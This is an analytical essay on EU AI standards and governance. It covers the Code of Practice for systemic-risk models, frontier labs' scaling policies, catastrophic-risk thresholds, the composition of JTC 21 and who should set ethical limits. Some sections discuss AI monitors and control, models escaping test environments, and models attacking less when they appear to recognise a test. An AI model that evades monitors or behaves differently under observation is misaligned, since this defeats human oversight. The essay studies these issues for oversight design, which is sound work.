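The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can designate others. The closest thing to a standard for these models is the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

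The Act reserves the presumption of conformity for harmonised standards, although *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describe the Code as giving developers that presumption. The Code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". A developer can rely on the Code to argue that it has complied, but the Commission's AI Office can disagree. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

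Commitment 4 covers the decision to accept a risk. The developer works through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. For each of the four, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond the model's present abilities.
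3. It explains how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. It applies these criteria with a safety margin.
5. It proceeds only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

Suppose a developer's second tier for cyberattacks begins when a model succeeds in half of 20 simulated break-ins, and its new model succeeds in 8. That score is below the threshold, but the testers may not have drawn out the model's best performance, and users may later give it better tools. With a reasonable safety margin, the developer would treat the model as having reached the tier.

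The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, as JTC 21's draft on risk management does. It doesn't specify which tier is too dangerous, and it allows estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticizes the Code for giving developers too little guidance on turning its requirements into a working system. Two developers could test equally dangerous models, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the Code.

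The Code is stricter than the draft in two other respects. It defines the "state of the art" as research and practice that "goes beyond best practice", whereas JTC 21's definition requires only generally accepted good practice. The developer must also send the AI Office its reasons for accepting the risk and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. A provider of hiring programs can usually keep such reasoning in its files until an authority asks for it.

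*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* criticises the Code because its four compulsory risks hardly mention fundamental rights. This criticism is largely right. The Code also tells developers to look for other systemic risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, but they have to assess these only if they themselves identify them as systemic. A model that slightly disadvantages millions of job applicants could therefore receive less attention than one that might help a single attacker.

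The Code's rule on proceeding covers a model's development and internal use as well as its sale. It is less clear how far the Act itself reaches. The breach at Hugging Face happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic has raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the breach but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. In November, the Commission was questioning both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

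### Who is responsible inside the company?

Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. A developer can divide them in its own way, but if it follows the arrangement below, as appropriate for its risks, it is presumed under the Code to have divided them properly.

| Responsibility | Who holds it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Oversee how the company assesses and reduces risk |
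| Ownership | Executives who run research or products | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run research or products, such as a chief risk officer | Help and check the risk owners, and conduct risk assessments |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit or a similar person, with outside help as appropriate | Tell the board whether the arrangements are adequate |

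*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that AI developers consider the "three lines of defence", a similar structure used by banks and other large companies. The research team is the first line, risk managers are the second, and internal auditors are the third. The head of research is still responsible for the risk. But she may also want to release the model before a competitor does, so someone with no stake in the release has to check her work. Uber's test programme in Arizona had no separate safety division when its car killed Elaine Herzberg.

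The Code also requires developers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing a large model properly takes many of the chips that the company could use to train the next one. A risk officer without a computing budget therefore has to ask the research department for permission to test the model. But Commitment 8 does not give the risk officer a veto, so the head of research could hear every objection and still release the model unless the chief executive or the board intervened.

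The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment and turns it into priorities and a checklist. It concentrates on how responsibilities are divided because it finds that this most needs clarification. The report considers the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, and compares them with practice in other safety-critical industries. It also applies the EU law principle that a rule should have practical effect, which counts against a company whose risk committee does little in practice.

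Outside assurance is also developing. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which OpenAI has begun admitting assessors from four organisations to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under protocols that cover conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic says that a trust that helps choose its directors can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. In the United States, Reuters reported on 3 December, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check the companies against.

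### Safeguards that depend on competitors

The largest developers also have their own frameworks. OpenAI's sets capability thresholds, as the Code requires. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This level did not rule out a release but required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework a few weeks earlier, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Developers may have good reason to revise a threshold as a model approaches it, since they learn what the old wording missed, but outsiders will find it hard to tell such a revision from one made for convenience.

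Some frameworks let safeguards depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) repeated a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Version 3.0 also turned some safeguards, including a demanding level of protection against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

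Other companies had similar clauses before Anthropic did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers did the same.

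Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to a passage from its policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This concern is reasonable if competitors would continue and the careful company's research makes their models safer, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing both.

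A competitor clause works much like the French railway rule GAMAB, because it compares a product with what is already in use. Its weakness is that small additions of risk accumulate. Suppose one company's unprotected model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and every further unprotected model adds 1 in 10,000. Each new developer can truthfully say that it adds little to the existing risk, but ten of them together double it.

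The Code itself contains such a clause, which exempts a developer from protecting a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. That makes sense, because a thief would gain little. The same reasoning would not excuse an agent that attacks another company's systems, because the attack harms its victims just as much even if other agents might have attacked them too.

Competitors can also lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and it could adopt them at a similar cost. A standard could require every company to do the same, so that one company's improvement would raise the minimum for all.

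According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe that Anthropic broke its word, and some now regard all such promises as worthless. The latter view goes too far, since in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which supports Anthropic's point that one company can achieve little alone. This is also an argument for binding rules, because a developer can rewrite its own framework when a promise becomes burdensome but can't rewrite a law that also covers its competitors.

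### Can a standard limit the probability of a catastrophe?

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation do put numbers on rare disasters. In the United States, nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. For large passenger aircraft, the benchmark for any single failure that would cause a catastrophe is about one in a billion flight hours. When regulators developed the aviation figure, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the allowance equally:

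1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers list the ways it could fail, measure how often each component breaks, and combine the results. An AI developer could try the same. If three safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100 and fail independently, all three will miss 1 attack in a million. But if 1 attack in 1,000 exploits a weakness that all three share, they will all miss about 1 in 1,000. Without much experience of real attacks, the developer can't know which figure is closer to the truth.

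Even nuclear engineers, with far better data, have been too optimistic. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had run for a total of about 14,500 years, and five had suffered severe core meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one every 2,900 reactor-years. Not all of these reactors were built to the modern benchmark. The same tsunami caused three of the meltdowns, but calculations that assume independent failures leave out shared causes of this kind.

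For an event that has never happened, a probability expresses a forecaster's degree of confidence, and well-informed forecasters disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median was 0.38% among "superforecasters", people who had predicted ordinary events very well. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. If a standard limited this risk to 1%, a company could pass or fail depending on which forecasters it consulted.

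Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is too much, for example by how many percentage points a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage. It would then use that limit to choose and justify capability thresholds. The company would rely mainly on these thresholds when deciding whether to release a model, because testers can measure capabilities.

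A standard could also limit how often warning signs of a catastrophe occur. By the rule of three, 3 million hours of testing without an agent breaking out of its isolation would support a limit of one escape per million hours. This assumes that models behave the same way in tests as they do elsewhere. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its incident, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested, so they may have attacked less partly because of the test.

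Numbers are most useful as part of a larger argument that others can examine, which engineers call a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" but says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

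### May a company set the limit for everyone?

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The physicists understood the reactions involved well enough to calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, whereas no comparable theory predicts what a new AI model will do. But the ethical difficulty is the same, since a few people chose an acceptable risk for everyone else without asking anyone outside the project.

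Companies routinely accept small risks on other people's behalf, and a robotaxi operator could not work otherwise. But a limit that is acceptable for the risk to one person can be far too loose for a risk to a whole population. HSE regards a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people at once, either nobody or everyone would die in a given year, and the expected number of deaths would be 8,000 a year.

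Compensation can't correct a company's choice either. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a company's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing it each year. The expected loss is $100 billion a year. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. Even if a law made it liable for all the damage, other people would still bear 99% of the risk, and no insurer could cover the difference.

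A company also can't control the total risk from all developers. If five developers each accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Somebody has to set a limit on their combined risk and divide it among them, as the aviation regulators did with the 100 possible failures, and no single developer has the authority to do that.

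The best argument for letting companies choose is that they understand their models better than any regulator and that delay can also do harm, for example by holding back a model that would have helped to find a new medicine. Their knowledge qualifies them to estimate the risk, but not to decide how much of it strangers should bear. Koessler and her colleagues want companies to define limits for now, but still regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to do so. A company may always set itself a stricter limit than the law does. Until the law sets a limit, a company should at least publish the one it uses.

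### Overseeing agents that work faster than people

Human oversight becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each takes 500 actions an hour. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can review 120 an hour, so the company would need more than 4,000 people working at once to review everything.

Developers therefore use other AI models as monitors, which check the agents' work and flag suspicious actions for people to review. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, it produces about 500 false alarms an hour, which four or five people can check. But if only one action in a million is harmful and the monitor catches 95% of those, reviewers will see about one real case for every 1,000 false alarms. They may stop reading carefully, as users do when they get too many permission requests from an agent. The monitor will also miss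 a harmful action about every 40 hours.

A standard should therefore require testing the monitor and the reviewers together, by planting harmful actions among ordinary ones. If the monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions and the reviewers stop 80% of those, the developer stops only 76% overall. Reporting only the 95% would make the developer's oversight look much better than it is. The test should also show whether the monitor misses the same things as the agents, which is more likely if both come from the same model.

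Stopping the agents also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, reports that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In that time, the 1,000 agents in the example would take almost 5,000 more actions. The monitor should therefore hold any action that is hard to reverse until somebody approves it.

This fits the advice of the Commission's science and ethics advisers. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement of 16 November 2026, recommends stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse, while less risky uses may develop faster. It also calls for Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that build them.

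Monitoring is expensive. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to its computing needs, and a company under pressure from competitors may be tempted to monitor less. A common requirement would impose the cost on all competing companies. But current rules offer little detail. Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026, and that the draft European standards only partly addressed the problems particular to agents.

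Some agents change their behaviour as they work, for example by storing memories or adjusting their plans. If nobody can trace those changes, the provider can't show that the agent in use is still the one it assessed. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent of this kind cannot currently meet the AI Act's requirements, and that better monitoring alone may not make it lawful. A provider that wanted to sell such an agent for use in hiring would first have to limit how far its behaviour could change, or find a way to record the changes.

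## Who should make these choices?

Under European law, legislators have set the aims of product safety since 1985, and standards bodies have worked out the technical means. Toys show this arrangement at its best. EU law forbids toys for small children with parts they could choke on, and a committee specified a test cylinder 31.7 mm wide. Any part that fits inside is too small. Legislators made the value judgement that toys must not choke children, and left the test to engineers, who knew more about how to detect the danger.

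This division of labour fails when the law doesn't specify the aim. The AI Act requires a hiring program to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and a residual risk that is "judged to be acceptable". Technical knowledge of hiring software isn't enough to decide how many qualified applicants it should be allowed to reject wrongly.

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that, under the Commission's original proposal, the real rule-making would happen in CEN and CENELEC, private bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. The European Parliament, they added, would have no binding veto over the standards these bodies wrote. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also objected to the Act's ambiguous wording, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory,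 which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Observatory argues that questions such as how much bias a system may have are normally for legislators or judges to decide.

One reply is that committees have always made value judgements. Even the toy cylinder involves one, because a wider cylinder would protect a few more children but also ban more harmless toys. But almost everyone agrees on the cylinder's purpose, while people who understand the four measures of fairness still disagree about which one a hiring program should satisfy.

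Another reply is that nobody has to follow a harmonised standard, so the committee isn't really making law. This matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Meroni* (1958) that European institutions may not delegate wide discretionary powers to private bodies. But companies may have less choice in practice. In a September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that following the standard can be the only practical way for a company to show that it complies. She added that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about how companies should design and use high-risk systems.

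### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who the others are or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory made a rough count by searching LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part, or whom other participants described as taking part. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a second rough count, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own Inclusiveness Task Group sent to its members and observers.

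| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | Spring 2025 |
| People counted | 143 | 146 of the 195 eligible |
| Corporations and consultancies | 55% | Less than half |
| Everyone else | 45% | More than half |

The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that, according to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This may be consistent with Corporate Europe Observatory's 55%, which consists of 54 people from corporations and 24 from consultancies. If those consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, the corporate share would fall to 38%.

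Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Suppose 74 of the 146 people who responded, just over half, had no tie to industry. Depending on how many of the 49 who didn't respond had such ties, the share without them among all 195 could be anywhere from 38% to 63%.

Headcounts also don't show who does the work. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people follow the drafting and at most five write the text. Another expert noticed people from seven countries expressing very similar opinions and later realised that they "all have the same line manager". Both sources were anonymous and spoke to a campaign group, so their accounts deserve some caution. Publishing each participant's employer would be an easy way to check them.

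National standards bodies hold the votes, and their committees seem less balanced than JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory found that two of the 89 members of Britain's AI committee came from civil society, and that 30 of the 52 listed members in the Netherlands came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations to JTC 21. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, but can influence the discussion that leads to it.

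EU law also gives four interests a right to representation, but not a vote. Small Business Standards (SBS) represents small companies, ANEC represents consumers, ECOS represents the environment and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) represents workers. SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which is some evidence that the largest companies don't control everything. But small companies sell AI too, and they may find strict requirements harder to afford. None of the four specifically represents welfare claimants or rejected job applicants. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, comes closest to representing them. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Equinet attended JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, along with about 200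 other participants.

### What taking part costs

Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, and some national bodies charge a membership fee. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. Newcomers also have to learn the procedures. One expert from a non-profit organisation told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months.

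The EU pays part of the cost for the four recognised organisations. According to the Commission, average annual grants are €1.65 million for SBS, €1.37 million for ANEC, €833,000 for ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. These sums cover their work on all kinds of standards, not only AI. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an expert spends 48 days a year on one of JTC 21's five working groups, at €500 a day plus €6,000 for travel. Covering all five groups would cost €150,000, which is about 40% of ETUC's grant but a negligible expense for a large technology company.

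The Commission's evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but they still struggle with the length of the process and a lack of specialist skills. Smaller groups without a grant have to find the money themselves.

### How one standard got through

The draft on quality management, prEN 18286, was the first of the standards requested for the AI Act to reach public enquiry, which closed in January 2026. During an enquiry, anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body without joining it. The national bodies also vote, and a draft can pass only if enough members support it and those members represent a large enough share of the population.

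The draft failed both tests and drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each comment, and experts who disagreed with a response could ask for reconsideration at a five-day meeting in London in March. CEN and CENELEC published the revised standard in July, and the Commission cited it in October.

National bodies rejected a text that the Commission urgently wanted, which is good evidence that the enquiry isn't a formality. The committee produced an acceptable version within about six months. But the working documents are confidential, so outsiders can't find out what the national bodies objected to or whether the revision changed any ethical choice. For example, a trade union that asked for stronger rights for people who complain could compare the two versions but not learn why the committee had accepted or refused its request.

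Some of the later standards may face less scrutiny. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* that JTC 21's specialists strongly opposed the exceptional measures of October 2025, which suspended the usual search for consensus. Critics thought the measures broke the standards bodies' own rules. A draft can now skip the final vote and leave comments for the next edition, so a provider could gain legal protection from a standard with known, uncorrected faults. But delay also harms the people the standards are meant to protect.

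### What the Commission checks

Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, and the Commission's AI Office reviews the drafts itself instead of hiring outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the Act's requirements.

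However, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that followed the proper procedure and matches the law. This leaves a gap where the law is vague. Both the Act and the draft standard on risk management let providers decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a reviewer could conclude that the standard matches the law. Even if the Commission checked the standard carefully, no one in public office would have decided how much risk is acceptable.

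The Commission's checklist for reviewers could close part of this gap. It requires standards to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and their tests to be reproducible. A reviewer who applied these criteria strictly could send back a draft that let two providers of similar hiring programs choose very different limits without a good reason.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Parliament can therefore force the Commission to reconsider, but cannot remove the standard.

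The Commission can also bypass the committee by writing common specifications if the standards arrive too late or do too little for fundamental rights. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but said it would reconsider if a finished standard failed its review. Common specifications would at least come from a public body that Parliament can question, but they would be harder to write well without the engineers who now work on JTC 21.

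The EU's rights agency, FRA, also has a formal role. It signed an agreement with CEN and CENELEC in January 2026 to contribute research and expertise to JTC 21. This should help a committee that has more engineers than human rights lawyers. But FRA has no vote, and JTC 21 had already finished a draft on risk management in December 2025, before sending it for public comment.

According to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026), FRA, CEN and CENELEC are also three of the five permanent members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, whose appointment the Commission announced on 1 June. The Commission must consult the forum when it drafts common specifications, so CEN and CENELEC can advise on rules that would replace their own work.

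### Can the public read the standards?

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission, holding that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest requires their disclosure. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request, and these should now include EN 18286.

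The Commission thinks the ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants, because a standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. On this view, people have a right to read the rules only after the committee has made the ethical choices in them. Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court has not settled the point.

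Her inquiry began with a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory in July 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the committee's minutes and working documents public, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

The Commission replied that it did not know the experts' affiliations. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. The Commission also argued that the expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules would exclude companies that make AI, and with them much of the expertise the committee needs. This is a good reason not to ban people with a commercial interest, but it doesn't explain why the public shouldn't know who they are. A committee can let an engineer from a hiring software company help write the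 bias standard and still name her employer.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and its review of the standards was meaningful. She still made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make those bodies' procedures more transparent. The Ombudsman published this request two days later.

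The decision weakens the claim that the Commission has neglected its duties. It doesn't settle whether a private committee should make these choices, since even a well-supervised committee can lack the authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

### The case for committees

The best argument for committees is that their members know things legislators don't. Deciding which events a system should log, or how to test a camera in the rain, requires experience building such systems. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that putting fundamental rights into product safety rules "might appear as a new challenge", but pointed out that more rights experts take part in this work than in work on other product safety standards. Companies are also more likely to follow a standard they helped write and their competitors accepted.

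This argument is convincing for technical means. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, who has long worked on standards, told Corporate Europe Observatory that leaving technical details out of the law has advantages, but that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights. JTC 21 is drafting a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. These specialists could help a committee see what is at stake, but their knowledge of moral philosophy would not give it a public mandate to make such decisions.

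Supporters also say that committees work faster than parliaments, but for AI they have not been noticeably faster so far. The EU took 38 months to turn the Commission's April 2021 proposal into the AI Act. The first citation of a standard came in October 2026, 41 months after the Commission first requested standards in May 2023. Parliament would probably have needed longer to write hundreds of pages of test methods, but it could have set a few limits in the Act itself.

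### Who else could decide?

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute compared three options for a standards committee in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2023). One option is for the committee to answer the ethical questions itself, but it lacks democratic legitimacy. Another is to write down only what people already agree on, as the standards body they studied had usually done. They argue that this would give a false sense of safety because it would leave the disputed questions to AI developers and users.

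They prefer a third option, "ethical disclosure by default". The standard would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reports, so that people close to each use could make informed decisions. The provider of the hiring program would have to run prescribed tests and publish how often it wrongly rejects qualified applicants in each group. An employer, a works council or an equality body could then judge whether those rates were good enough. Under JTC 21's draft on bias, by contrast, the provider's choices stay in a file that the public can't see.

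Disclosure makes bad choices easier to challenge, and a committee can require it without agreeing on what fairness means. But it works only if somebody with power acts on the information. An employer who saves money with a hiring program may accept a high rate of wrongful rejections, and a works council represents current employees rather than applicants. A standard that requires disclosure therefore also needs to set a minimum level of protection that local decision-makers can't waive.

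Other remedies would change who sets that minimum. The table applies each to the limit on wrongful rejections.

| Remedy | Who would set the limit? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical disclosure by default | Employers and others close to the use | Applicants may have no say |
| Funded seats for affected groups | The committee, with applicants' representatives on it | A few seats are easy to outvote |
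| Citizens' panels | A public body, after hearing the panel | The body can ignore the advice |
| Limits in law | Legislators, or the Commission on their behalf | Slow to correct |

Funding committee seats for representatives of affected people would help most while experts are drafting the standard, because someone who knows how suspending a benefit affects a family can point out a harm that engineers have missed. Funding alone wouldn't be enough, so if these representatives can't vote, the committee should at least have to publish its reasons for rejecting their proposals. It is also unclear who may speak for job applicants, who have no organisation and may want different things from one another.

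Citizens' panels avoid this problem by choosing ordinary people to reflect the population. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the NHS should offer, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. The council heard from experts and then advised on questions such as whether a patient's age should count. In 2006, most members supported exceptions to the usual cost limits for people in immediate danger of death, but NICE declined to adopt such a general rule, explaining that it also had to consider the anonymous patients who would lose out. A panel on hiring programs could work in the same way, as long as the body it advised had to respond publicly.

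Legislators have the strongest claim to set the limit, because voters can remove them. JTC 21 could still write the rest of the standard. It could publish a list of the ethical choices in each draft, with the main options and their likely effects, and the Commission could refer the most important ones to Parliament and the member states. For the hiring program, engineers would estimate how many people each limit would harm and what it would cost to meet, and legislators would choose the limit. Legislators can be lobbied too, and might choose badly, but the public would know whom to hold responsible. For the same reason, legislators have the strongest claim to set limits on catastrophic risk, which developers of the most capable models now set for everyone.

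### One standard for many countries

The problem is harder for international standards because countries also disagree about the values. Under EU law, a neutral hiring rule that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is discrimination unless the employer can justify it. American law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give enforcing it low priority. China requires providers of public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a duty that would conflict with freedom of expression in many other countries.

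Acceptable physical risk also differs between countries. In 2023, about 1.26 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, compared with about 0.5 in Great Britain. A self-driving car that caused one death per 100 million miles would be safer than the average American driver but about twice as dangerous as the average British one. A global standard that required cars to be "at least as safe as human drivers" would set very different limits in the two countries.

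Moral attitudes also vary, though perhaps less than laws do. For *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to online dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Respondents around the world tended to favour the young over the old, but this preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The respondents were volunteers with internet access, many of them young men, so the results do not show what each country's population would accept.

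When societies disagree, writers of global standards often leave the disputed point open. ISO/IEC Guide 51 refers to "the current values of society" without specifying which society. Committees can also turn a requirement into a recommendation, or prescribe a process that leads to different results in different places. These methods make agreement possible, but they can leave a company with a certificate that gives little information about how safe its product is.

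An international standard can also bring a value judgement from one setting into another. ISO's general definition of risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and a company's objectives include profit. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies weigh profit against human rights. ISO/IEC 42001 uses a similar concept of risk, and the dispute over whether Europe could use the standard delayed JTC 21's own work on quality management by more than a year.

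Europe can't easily ignore international standards. World Trade Organization rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on them unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. CEN and CENELEC also have agreements with ISO and IEC that favour shared texts. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were adopted directly from international ones. Shared standards have benefits, especially for small companies that can't afford to redesign their products for every market. But ANEC and ETUC have no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, and taking part there would roughly double the work.

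A global committee could reduce the conflict by agreeing on how to measure a risk and letting each country set its own limit. Measurement also involves value judgements. France, for example, restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, which American employers routinely record, so the method would need to allow for different data. With such a method, a provider could test its hiring program once and use the result everywhere. If the program wrongly rejected 1 in 70 qualified applicants, the provider could sell it in a country that allowed 1 in 50 but would have to improve it for one that allowed only 1 in 100.
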